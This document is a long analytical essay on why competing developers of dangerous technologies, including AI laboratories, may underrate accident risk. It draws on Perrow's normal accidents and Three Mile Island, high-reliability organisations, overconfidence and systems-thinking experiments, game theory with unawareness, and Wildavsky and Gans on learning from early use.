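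A laboratory can share a safety finding more easily than it can fund the research behind it. When a disaster would hurt everyone, a laboratory that knows how to prevent it wants its rivals to know too. But it has reason to keep the finding to itself if an accident would hurt only the firm that caused it, as in the simulations in *To regulate or not*, because a rival's setback would help it. Some research, as Karnofsky notes, makes systems both safer and easier to build. A laboratory may withhold such research even though a rival's use of it would have protected the laboratory too.

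Competition can sometimes encourage safety work. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky argues that a leading company can develop cheap safety measures that others then copy, and that a reputation for responsibility helps it recruit. This may well work for cheap measures that show results quickly, but it helps less with slow research whose most likely result is a reason to stop. Karnofsky thinks that reducing the risk to a low level will require government rules that apply to everyone.

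### Secrecy keeps accidents apart

Near misses can reveal a danger before it does serious harm, but only to people who hear about them. Suppose five laboratories use a design with the same hidden fault, and each has a 20 percent chance in any year of a near miss that would expose it. A laboratory that learns only from its own near misses will take five years on average to discover the fault. If all five share their reports, the chance of discovering it within a year rises to 67 percent (1 − 0.8^5), and the average wait falls to about a year and a half.

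Racers have particular reasons not to share accident reports, which may reveal what a system can do or how it works. Karnofsky warns that news of an impressive capability can push less careful developers to race harder. He wants companies to publish safety techniques widely but guard other information closely, and a single accident report may contain both. Companies that cooperate must also avoid breaking laws against collusion.

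But secrecy does not depend on competition. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Telling others might help them develop a defence, or might show them how to make a weapon. The scientists would have a good reason for silence even if no other team existed, and consulting everyone who might face the same choice would spread the dangerous knowledge further. Separate teams may also be unaware of each other, so people do not always know whom to consult.

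The hydrogen bomb shows why outsiders may object to secrecy. According to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked until the late 1970s, and each had decided to keep the secret. Journalists at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it in 1979. They argued that secrecy let a small security elite set nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny, and that the benefit of ending this outweighed the help their article might give to countries seeking the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues treat the publication as an example of acting alone. But if the journalists were right, secrecy had also kept out people who might have noticed mistakes.

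Danzig proposes sharing selected information with opponents. In the CNAS report he recommends agreed systems for reporting accidents and common plans for handling them, because a rival's escaped pathogen or faulty AI system could do a country as much damage as its own. He cites the nuclear powers as a precedent, since they set up hotlines and inspections while they were still adversaries. Those arrangements took long negotiations, and Danzig describes the results as imperfect.

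### People believe what lets them continue

A racer may have good information and still read it too hopefully. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, reviews evidence on overconfidence, or being more confident than one's accuracy justifies. People find it easier to think of reasons they are right than reasons they might be wrong. Frequent and immediate feedback can correct this. Weather forecasters predict rain over the next few days well because they soon find out whether it fell, but they do less well with rarer events such as hurricanes. Developers of a new and dangerous technology are more like hurricane forecasters, and secrecy removes some of the feedback they could have had.

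McDermott describes a set of experiments, from research she co-authored, in which researchers compared people's expectations of success in simulated war games with their decisions. Players tended to be overconfident, and those who were more overconfident were more likely to attack. The pattern was stronger among men. But these players overrated their chances against an opponent, which is different from underrating the danger of a weapon to its owner. The experiments therefore support the claim that rivals fight or race too readily, but only indirectly support the claim that they overlook accidents.

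Rivalry can also reward people for deceiving themselves. A confident leader attracts allies and may persuade an opponent to back down. Someone who is only pretending to be confident may reveal it through expression or behaviour, so a leader who really is confident is more convincing. This explanation applies only when there are people to convince, and in a competition these include opponents and undecided supporters. An AI company trying to win over investors or recruits could face a similar temptation, although the war games did not test that.

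Wishful thinking also occurs without a race. McDermott gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft whose early promoters said that they could overcome its technical problems and that the known risks were worth taking. Crashes killed more than sixty people, and the military has since grounded the aircraft repeatedly. Her explanation relies on people having reason to champion the project and doesn't require a rival aircraft. The example also partly fits the first account, since the promoters evidently saw some of the risks they called worth taking.

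An observer often cannot tell from behaviour alone whether actors accepted the danger or persuaded themselves that it was smaller. Suppose that five actors have no private prize, but each overestimates the value of a harmful step by 0.5 because it wants to go ahead. The chance that at least one takes the step is 84 percent, the same as when their estimates were accurate on average and the prize was 0.5. The actors' private estimates would help to distinguish the two cases, as would the judgement of equally informed people with nothing to gain.

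A developer may judge the technology's danger realistically but misjudge its own share of it. Karnofsky says that a developer can easily be biased towards thinking its own systems safer than everyone else's. Suppose two laboratories would each have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster if they won, but each believes that its own risk is 10 percent and its rival's is 30. Each laboratory's estimates average 20 percent, so neither seems complacent about the technology as a whole. Yet each believes that beating the other would cut the danger by two thirds. Both therefore hurry to make the outcome safer, but hurrying raises the true risk whoever wins. A developer can make this error only if it has a rival to compare itself with. The error could also explain how company leaders can sincerely warn of disaster while building the technology as fast as they can.

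The experimental evidence for this error is mixed. McDermott reports that people overestimate how well they do on difficult tasks, but also tend to think that others do better. On easy tasks they underestimate themselves but think they are better than others. Making a poorly understood technology safe is surely difficult, so this research suggests that laboratories would overrate their own safety and rate their rivals' even higher. They would then have less reason to race for the sake of safety, though they would still underestimate the danger they create. Research on planning suggests the opposite. People underestimate how long their own tasks will take but not how long other people's will, apparently because they think about their plans and neglect their past experience. A laboratory might therefore be too hopeful about finishing its own safety work in time, judge a rival's schedule more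 realistically, and so think itself the safer of the two.

McDermott suggests several ways to reduce overconfidence. Decision-makers can list reasons why they might be wrong, appoint someone to argue the opposite case, or make predictions and check them in a setting where mistakes do little harm. Leaders do not always welcome opposing arguments. In 1980, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance opposed President Jimmy Carter's plan to rescue American hostages in Iran, and Carter held the decisive meetings when Vance could not attend. These methods also take time, which McDermott says leaders in a crisis often feel they do not have. Competitors in a race are under the same pressure for as long as it lasts, so a laboratory that stops to check its own optimism may lose ground to one that does not.

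## The view that complex systems defeat foresight with or without a race

On the third account, people cannot work out in advance how the parts of a complicated system will affect each other or how a society will respond to it, even when they have no rivals. A laboratory that stopped to check its own optimism might therefore still fail to foresee what its technology would do.

The sociologist Robert Merton gave an early version of this account in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He listed five reasons actions have results that nobody expected. People lack knowledge. They make errors, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They want the immediate result so much that they ignore later ones, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Their values may require an action regardless of its consequences. Finally, a prediction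 can change people's behaviour so that it does not come true. Merton thought Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers had failed in this way, because it encouraged them to organise.

A race clearly makes people focus more on immediate results, but ignorance and error would trouble a lone inventor too. Merton also pointed out that gaining knowledge takes time and effort, so even a sensible person acts before knowing everything. A race makes that time and effort harder to spare.

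David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, added a problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). At first people can still change a technology, but in his words "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge still proposed remedies, which Genus and Stirling list in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). They include keeping several technical options open and choosing designs that tolerate error. Many small units of production, for example, leave more room to change course than a few very large ones. These remedies help people stay able to respond to harm without having to predict it.

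The dilemma also rests on assumptions, which *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) groups under time, knowledge and power. The assumptions about power matter most in a race, because even at the early stage, when change is easy, a single racer can change only its own version of the technology.

### How small failures combine

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known argument that some accidents are unavoidable. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classified systems by two properties. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect each other in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily understand. It has tight coupling when a disturbance in one part spreads quickly to others, with little slack and few substitutes to absorb it. *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow 2001) gives examples of all four combinations.

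| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools | Universities, research firms |

Engineers can understand how a dam fails, even when the failure is disastrous. A university is full of surprises, but it usually has time to find a substitute teacher or reverse a bad decision. In the top right cell, failures combine in ways that nobody expected and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow calls the result a normal accident because it follows from the nature of the system, though he accepts that it may be rare.

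Harm in complex systems is hard to foresee partly because failures can combine in so many ways. A plant with 1,000 parts has 1,000 possible single failures, and its engineers can consider each one. But it also has 499,500 possible pairs of failures, about 166 million sets of three and more than 41 billion sets of four. Most of these combinations are harmless, but no one can test them all to find the harmful ones.

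Perrow's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Just after four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The water cooling the reactor grew hotter and expanded, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but radioactive decay kept heating the fuel. Emergency pumps started, but closed valves blocked their pipes, and no one noticed for eight minutes.

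The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed. The indicator light showed only whether the valve had power, not its position.

The falling pressure in the reactor suggested a leak, but the rising water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the pressure, suggested too much water. The level was rising partly because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into the tank. The operators had no gauge for the water around the core, and they had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely. When emergency pumps began adding about 1,000 gallons a minute, they switched off one pump and cut the flow from the other to under 100. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and more than half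 of the core melted.

Perrow attributes the accident to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four on its own. Someone assessing each failure in advance could reasonably have judged it not very dangerous.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen Three Mile Island

Some people had come close to foreseeing the accident. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. Their reactor was running at about 9 percent of capacity, and they found the fault before it damaged the core. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn its customers. The company had still not done so when the Pennsylvania accident happened, a year and a half after the one in Ohio. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer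 at a public utility, had separately described how such an accident would unfold, and his report had reached both the manufacturer and the regulator.

Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), tells this story himself and argues that such warnings stand out only after an accident. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety incidents a year. Some of the manufacturer's experts also feared the opposite danger, that leaving the emergency pumps on would overfill the system. After the accident, the manufacturer told operators to leave them on. That advice proved dangerous at another plant some months later, and the manufacturer moved back towards its old instructions.

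Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, argues that it was not. He attributes the accident to management failures, especially in passing on information, and thinks Perrow's theory fits relatively few accidents. The Davis-Besse memo supports him. At least two groups of engineers had imagined this accident, which undercuts Perrow's claim that no one can see the warning of an unimaginable event. Perrow's weaker claim, that the organisation could not tell which of its many warnings deserved attention, holds up better. Neither explanation requires a race. The manager who did not act on the memo said his office was busy with more urgent matters, which apparently included new safety standards.

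Perrow also concedes in *Accidents, Normal* that the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez accidents all came from large, avoidable mistakes, so the theory does not cover some of the worst industrial accidents of its own period. He concludes something else from Bhopal, where a gas leak from a chemical plant killed thousands of people, which is that an industry can go for decades without a catastrophe while running a serious risk of one. The US government later counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly if the wind, the hour or the distance to the nearest houses had been different.

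### Experiments on people and complicated systems

Laboratory studies can test the claim about human understanding more directly because they can leave out rivals and commercial pressure. In one of the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner's simulations, participants could do as they liked with a poor farming region. They typically improved its medical care and harvests, and everything seemed to go well at first, but the population outgrew the food supply and famine followed some years later.

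*Dietrich Dorner* (2008), a blog summary of his book *The Logic of Failure*, describes a larger study in which 48 people each served as mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated small town with more than 2,000 variables, for ten simulated years. Many ruined the town, though others ran it well. Intelligence test scores were poor predictors of success. According to Dörner, the better mayors asked more often why things happened and tested their guesses, while the worse ones took theirs for granted. That some people managed well counts against the strongest version of the third account. But the mayors could observe the town for ten simulated years and correct their mistakes, which the builders of a dangerous technology may not be able to do.

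John Sterman, who studies complex systems at MIT, found large errors in a much simpler setting. In the beer distribution game, described in his *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place their own, and deliveries take several weeks. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week and an unfilled order costs a dollar. The only change during the game comes in the fifth week, when customers go from buying 4 cases a week to buying 8.

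Sterman analysed 11 teams over 36 simulated weeks. Their costs averaged about $2,000, ten times the cost under a good ordering rule. Orders to the factory rose to an average peak of 32 cases a week, although customers never bought more than 8. The players neglected goods they had ordered but not yet received. Someone who is 10 cases short, and orders 10 more every week until the first delivery arrives four weeks later, ends up with 40. Afterwards most players blamed wild swings in customer demand that had never happened.

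The game did include some competition, since the team with the lowest costs won a small pot of money. But a team gained nothing by rushing and would have won with foresight, so the prize can hardly explain the errors.

*Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (2007), by Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney, describes a related mistake about stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that builds up, such as water in a bath, and flows fill or drain it. They asked 212 graduate students at MIT to sketch how carbon dioxide emissions would have to change for the amount in the air to level off. About 84 percent drew paths that could not work, usually because more gas was still entering the air than leaving it. If 10 units enter each year and 5 leave, cutting the inflow to 8 still adds 3 units a year. Many people expect the stock to rise and fall with the inflow, so they think a danger is shrinking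 when it is only growing more slowly.

People also overrate how much they already understand. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, then to write step-by-step explanations of a few of them and rate themselves again. The ratings fell after the explanations, both in the first study of 16 graduate students and in later studies of other groups. Rozenblit and Keil named this overrating the illusion of explanatory depth. The drop was larger for devices than for facts, procedures or the plots of films. One likely cause is that people can see some of a device's parts and mistake this for knowing how the parts work.

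People can overestimate how well they understand a device even when they have no rival, and asking them to explain how it works reduces this illusion. The exercise worked for a zip partly because a correct explanation exists, and people could tell that theirs fell short. Developers of a new technology may have no complete explanation to compare with their own.

### Organisations that seldom fail

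Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others doubted that complexity made accidents inevitable, because they had studied hazardous systems that people ran for years with very few accidents. These included aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids, which they called high-reliability organisations. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini described how such organisations put safety alongside performance, train constantly, learn from small mistakes and keep backups for people as well as machines.

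Perrow thought that systems both complex and tightly coupled posed a dilemma that might be insoluble. They need central control because tight coupling leaves no time to consult, but they also need local control because only the people on the spot can make sense of an unexpected failure. La Porte and Consolini reported that these organisations switch between central and local control. On a carrier, decisions follow rank in quiet periods, but when aircraft are landing in quick succession, authority passes to whoever has the relevant skill.

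Dulac, Marais and Leveson, in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), reply that these organisations did not face Perrow's problem. Air traffic controllers work in separate sectors and keep planes far apart, so a mistake in one place seldom spreads. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather. La Porte and Consolini wrote that the people in such organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is not true of racers with a new technology. Dulac and colleagues offer the space shuttle as a better comparison. The shuttle had a little over 4,000 critical components and flew with over 3,000 waivers for them, which allowed launches despite unresolved problems.

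They also think Perrow was too pessimistic. He was right that backups add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and led to a partial meltdown. But designers can remove hazardous materials, simplify the system or separate its parts. Designers can also prepare for a harm without knowing its cause, as when a ship carries lifeboats although nobody can list every way it might sink.

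The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In one case, during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba toward Florida. Someone had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. Each event was harmless by itself, and the test was meant to make the system more reliable.

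Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. According to Perrow, Sagan added that groups within the military protected their own interests, so training was poor and people often failed to learn from accidents. In later work, Sagan argued that backups can do more harm than good. Suppose each of two safeguards fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. If a shared cause also disables both once in 10,000 times, they fail together about a hundred times as often, and people relying on them may take bolder risks because they believe the one-in-a-million figure.

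The absence of an accidental nuclear war is weaker evidence for high reliability than it looks. Even if the chance of one had been 1 percent a year, there would have been about a 64 percent chance of getting through the 44 years from the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 to Sagan's book without one. Sagan's cases also don't separate the effects of complexity from those of rivalry, since the superpowers kept their weapons on alert in response to each other.

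The dispute has been hard to settle partly because researchers disagree about how to apply the terms. Perrow classes dams as tightly coupled but linear, whereas Dulac and colleagues hold that tight coupling itself leads to interactive complexity. If they are right, the two dimensions of Perrow's table are really one. Even counting failures takes judgement. Perrow finds four at Three Mile Island, while the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, lists six. The opposing theory has the same problem. Roberts defined a high-reliability organisation as one that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not, and Dulac and colleagues object that almost any surviving organisation would qualify. If analysts decide that a system was complex only after it has failed, or loosely coupled only because it has not, no accident record can refute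 either theory. Perrow cites one attempt to avoid this problem, a study by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry and supported his theory.

### What a race would add

If the third account is right, ending a race would not end the accidents. Perrow says the typical system accident happens when no one is under pressure and no one has done anything seriously wrong. But he also says that pressure to produce makes small failures more common. If an accident needs four independent failures at once, doubling the chance of each makes the accident 16 times as likely.

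A race also leaves less time for testing. Suppose a dangerous interaction has a 1 percent chance of appearing in each week of testing. A developer who tests for a year has about a 41 percent chance of seeing it, and one who tests for three months has about a 12 percent chance. The slower developer does much better but will still probably miss it. A 90 percent chance of seeing it would require more than four years of testing.

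Slack also tends to disappear. Dulac and colleagues describe how NASA tried to justify the shuttle's budget by flying more missions, which left less time for maintenance and testing. Before the Columbia accident in 2003, NASA managers gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a construction deadline for the space station. NASA was under pressure from its funders at the time but had no rival to beat. A race is therefore one of several sources of haste, though a racer cannot easily postpone a deadline that depends on a rival's progress.

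Competition can also make systems more tightly coupled. Perrow contrasts the reactors that American utilities adopted with a Canadian design that was reportedly safer and more forgiving but far less efficient. He also notes that most systems that began as complex and tightly coupled became safer as people gained experience and redesigned them. Air traffic control, for example, became less tightly coupled once better technology let controllers keep aircraft in separate narrow routes. A developer in a race may have to build the next version before it has learned enough from the last one to know which parts to separate.

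## Harms that the players of a game cannot conceive of

Some harms occur to nobody in advance, unlike the Three Mile Island accident, which at least two groups of engineers had imagined before it happened. Game theory struggles to describe such harms because it normally assumes that players know every possible move and outcome. In *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, Schipper (2021) quotes the economist George Shackle's 1972 complaint that the theory leaves out surprise, which Shackle thought the most powerful element in war. Since the late 1980s, economists and logicians have tried to model players who have not thought of a possibility, which is different from lacking information about it.

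### Thinking a harm impossible and never thinking of it

Someone who has never thought of a failure may behave much like someone who thinks it impossible, since neither prepares for it. Schipper (2009), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, distinguishes the two with an example of someone buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. Under contract 1 the buyer pays for the lawsuit, and under contract 2 the seller does. Contract 3 is like contract 2, except that the buyer pays the seller extra if no lawsuit happens.

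A buyer who thinks the lawsuit is impossible is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but dislikes contract 3, because he expects to make the extra payment. A buyer who missed the clauses about the lawsuit in a long document is indifferent among all three. No probability of a lawsuit can explain the second buyer's choices. If he gave the lawsuit a probability of zero, he would have to give its absence a probability of one, and he would then dislike contract 3 because of the extra payment.

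Being unaware of an event is hard to distinguish in a test from giving it zero probability. Li (2008) points out in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability* that asking people to rank bets on an event makes them aware of it. The difference still matters for how a firm could correct its mistake. If a firm thinks a failure is impossible, it can write that assumption down and ask someone to check it, but it has no assumption to write down if it has never thought of the failure.

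### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Economists usually describe a player's knowledge with a state space, a list of all the ways the world might be. The player knows whatever is true in every state they consider possible. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) shows that such a model cannot represent a player who is unaware of some things but knows others.

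One proposal requires unawareness to have three properties. First, someone who is unaware of an event doesn't know that it has happened, and doesn't know that they don't know. Second, nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular event, although they may suspect that they are missing something. Third, someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose a firm is unaware of some failure, and let S be the statement "the firm does not know that it is unaware of this failure". The firm is unaware of its own unawareness, so by the first property it doesn't know S. But S is true in every state, because nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a particular event. A player in a standard model knows everything that is true in every state, so the firm does know S. This is a contradiction, so the firm cannot have been unaware of the failure. In symbols, U(E)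 is the set of states where the firm is unaware of event E, K(E) is the set where it knows E, and Ω is the whole list:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Dekel and colleagues show that even if a modeller doesn't assume that players know everything that is true in every state, a much weaker assumption implies that a player who is unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing. The weaker assumption is that a player who is aware of a statement knows obvious truths about it, such as that it implies itself. They argue that the problem arises because the same states describe the world both as the modeller sees it and as the player sees it. If a player has never thought of a failure, the states in that player's mind shouldn't include it.

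Some researchers dispute how much the theorem rules out. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (Fritz and Lederman, 2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models can represent two of them. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2024) proposes a different definition of knowledge, under which the standard model can represent unawareness.

### Giving each player a smaller game

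The best-known remedies let a player conceive of less than the modeller does. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaces the single state space with several separate spaces, some with richer vocabularies than others. In a space whose vocabulary is too poor to describe a failure, the claim that the failure occurs is neither true nor false. The true state of the world may belong to a rich space while the player considers only states from a poorer one.

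*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) models games played move by move in which players may not know every possible move. It describes the game as the modeller sees it, along with each version that a player might believe to be the real one. In one example, player A can stop, which gives both players a payoff of 1, or let player B move. A knows of only one move B could make, which would leave A with nothing, so A stops. B has another move that would have made continuing better for A, but A has never thought of it.

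An ordinary Nash equilibrium doesn't fit this game because A cannot respond to a move it cannot imagine. Halpern and Rêgo instead look for a set of strategies in which each player does its best in the game it believes it is playing. They prove that every game of this kind has such an equilibrium. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Rêgo and Halpern, 2007) treats a player as a different agent once its view of the game changes.

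Theorists have mostly applied these methods to problems other than technology races. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2026) lists applications that include political campaigns, insurance contracts and the disclosure of information, but no technology races. The two-firm race is nevertheless simple enough to show how the approach would work.

In the earlier case, two firms know about a 20 percent risk from carelessness but overlook a second failure with a 50 percent chance, which raises the total risk to 60 percent. They choose as if the known risk were the only one, and in that smaller game carelessness is better for each firm whatever its rival does.

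| Who sees the second failure | What the firms choose | What each firm expects | True expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | Both careless | 4 | 2 each |
| One firm | Both careless | 2 for the firm that sees it, 4 for the other | 2 each |
| Both firms, and each knows the other does | Both careful or both careless | 5 or 2 | 5 or 2 each |

If only one firm sees the second failure, it knows that its rival will be careless, so it does best to be careless too. It would gain by telling the rival, because it would get 5 instead of 2 if both were careful. But the rival may suspect that the warning is a trick to slow it down.

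Even when both firms see the failure, each must still trust the other to be careful. Unawareness changes what the firms do only if the harm they have missed is large enough. If the second failure had less than a 37.5 percent chance, the total risk would be below 50 percent, and two fully informed firms would race anyway.

### When play never reveals what is missing

Playing a game can show players what they have overlooked. Schipper distinguishes learning, which rules out possibilities, from discovery, which adds them. In one of his examples, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She has overlooked the option that is best for the agent and leaves her with nothing. She delegates, and discovers the option when the agent takes it. The next time, she does the job herself. Her first choice was rational given what she knew, but it could not last, because making it changed her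 view of the game.

Schipper then gives the manager an option that the agent doesn't know about and that would lead to the best result for both. She can use it only if the agent first makes a choice that looks poor to anyone unaware of what could follow. The agent never makes that choice, so never discovers the option. Schipper proves that in every finite game of this kind, rational play can lead to a point where nobody discovers anything more. Some players may still be unaware of important possibilities, and he thinks this is probably typical of real life.

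Careful firms could end up in a similar position. Suppose carelessness had a 60 percent chance of leading to the known failure, and both firms were careful for that reason. They would never encounter the second failure, so being unaware of it would not harm them. If engineers later cut the known risk to 20 percent, both firms would become careless and be exposed to the second failure for the first time, with no evidence of it in their safety record.

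Careless firms may not discover the hidden failure either. If it strikes in only 1 percent of careless races, 50 such races have about a 61 percent chance of passing without it (0.99^50). Players may also misread a failure when it happens. Foo and Schipper note that unless a model rules this out, players may invent past events to explain how they got where they are. Firms hit by the hidden failure might blame the one they already knew about. Schipper's players can also use a discovery the next time they play, but racers may not get to play again after a disaster that ruins them all.

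### Revising beliefs after a discovery

Bayes' rule, the usual method for revising beliefs, shifts probability among possibilities that a person has already listed, but it cannot add a new one. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes a rule for adding one. The new possibility receives some of the probability, and the probabilities of the old ones shrink in proportion, so the odds between them stay the same.

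Suppose a careless firm gives itself an 80 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of the known failure, then discovers the second failure and gives it a 50 percent chance. The chance of success falls to 40 percent and the chance of the known failure alone falls to 10 percent, so the odds between them are still four to one. Karni and Vierø apply the same rule when people discover a new link between familiar things, such as standing water and yellow fever.

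The rule doesn't set the probability of the new failure. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayes' rule doesn't set people's initial beliefs either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but in a race the missing probability can determine what happens. Two firms could discover the new failure on the same day and both follow the rule, yet one could give it a probability of 20 percent and the other 50. They would then put the total risk at 36 and 60 percent, and the lower estimate would be enough to start the race.

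Li argues that a discovery can also change the relative odds of outcomes already considered. In her example, Alex thinks an urn contains only black and white balls, because he cannot tell red from black. When he learns about the red balls, he realises that some he had counted as black were red. He now considers black less likely relative to white, which violates the proportional rule. A firm that had mistaken early signs of a new kind of failure for signs of a known kind would have to revise its odds in the same way.

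### Preparing for a harm that nobody can name

People may suspect that they have missed something without knowing what it is. Halpern and Rêgo represent this suspicion with a "virtual" move, which the player cannot describe but whose payoffs the player can guess. They compare this to how a chess program looks a certain number of moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is. In a war, a side that suspects its enemy has some unimagined technology might become more willing to seek peace.

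Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, use people's suspicion that there are things they are unaware of to defend precaution as a rule of thumb when they may face unpleasant surprises. In related work, they show that under standard logics of belief and awareness, a player cannot believe that there are things it is unaware of. They argue that experience can still support the idea, because people remember earlier surprises and see others overlook things.

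A firm whose earlier products brought no bad surprises could also become too confident. Precaution works less well in a race than for someone deciding alone, because a careless rival can still cause the unforeseen harm.

A sceptic could object that the theory of unawareness is unnecessary because a sensible firm can add "something else goes wrong" to its list of outcomes and give it a probability. Unawareness then becomes ordinary risk, and for a single choice only the average risk matters. The virtual move is already similar to this added outcome. Halpern and Rêgo also show that each of their games corresponds to a standard game with matching equilibria, though only a modeller who sees every branch can construct the standard game.

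The firm still has to choose the probability, with little to base it on. *Climate Change* summarises Grant and Quiggin's argument that decision-makers cannot assign probabilities to events they are unaware of, even if they know a very damaging hazard may exist. A firm could count how often similar projects have gone wrong in unexpected ways, but rivals could disagree about which projects are similar.

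A firm that knows a danger only as "something else" must also guess whether care would reduce it. Suppose the firm gives this danger a 50 percent chance. If only careless firms face it, the total risk from carelessness is 60 percent, and care is the better choice against a careful rival. If careful firms face it just as often, every payoff in the original game halves. Carelessness against a careful rival then yields 4 and care yields 2.5, so the firms race.

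Allowing for "something else" going wrong also does little to help a firm interpret evidence. To apply Bayes' rule to a strange test result, the firm must judge how likely that result would be if something else were wrong, which is hard when it cannot describe the failure. The sceptic is right about a single choice between rivals who agree on the size of the unknown risk and on how far care would reduce it. For a firm deciding what to test, "something else" is a reason to search widely and keep a way to stop, but it gives the engineers no particular place to look.

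## The view that harm is learned by building and using

Engineers who don't know where to look for a failure can still use the technology and watch what happens. According to the fourth account, people mostly discover harm this way, so waiting for proof of safety may only prolong their ignorance. On this view, racing has a benefit that the first three accounts leave out, because it brings a technology into use sooner.

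The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", the demand that nobody introduce a technology before solving the problems it creates. Trial and error means accepting small dangers to avoid or reduce large ones. With fewer trials, people have fewer mistakes to learn from, and more errors go uncorrected. Suppressing one risk may also push people towards another they have less practice handling.

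Wildavsky drew a related contrast between anticipation and resilience, and the blogger marhar (2007) reproduces his definitions. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, for example by forbidding the sale of certain drugs. Resilience is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest", such as a drug industry's ability to develop new medicines for new diseases. Resilience doesn't require anyone to predict the danger correctly, and Wildavsky thought it was usually the better strategy. AEI (2024), an American think tank, used his work to criticise SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. It objected that the bill seemed to rely on a government committee to choose the right safety measures.

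On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) asked in *Trial Without Error* whether the accident refuted his thesis that taking no risk is the highest risk of all. He thought it did not, since mistakes and accidents are part of life. But the accident also shows that trial and error works only if people pass on what they learn, which the reactor's manufacturer had not done after the valve failure at Davis-Besse.

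Wildavsky also accepted that some errors are too large to learn from. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) describes a hypothetical society so fragile that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. People there would have to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover". The case for early use therefore depends on whether people can survive the harm and stop it once they see it.

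### When early use pays

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), by the economist Joshua Gans, presents a two-period model in which a regulator decides how widely society should use a technology that may be harmful. Full use brings a benefit b in each period but also does damage d, which is larger than b, if the technology is harmful. Only use can reveal the harm. Full use in the first period is certain to reveal it, and use at half scale reveals it half the time.

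Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, both periods count equally, and the regulator must choose between full use and none. If the chance of harm is q, full use in the first period is worth 1 − 4q on average. If the technology proves harmless, the regulator continues and society gains another 1. If it proves harmful and people can stop using it, the second period adds nothing. The expected total is (1 − 4q) + (1 − q), or 2 − 5q, which is positive when q is below 40 percent.

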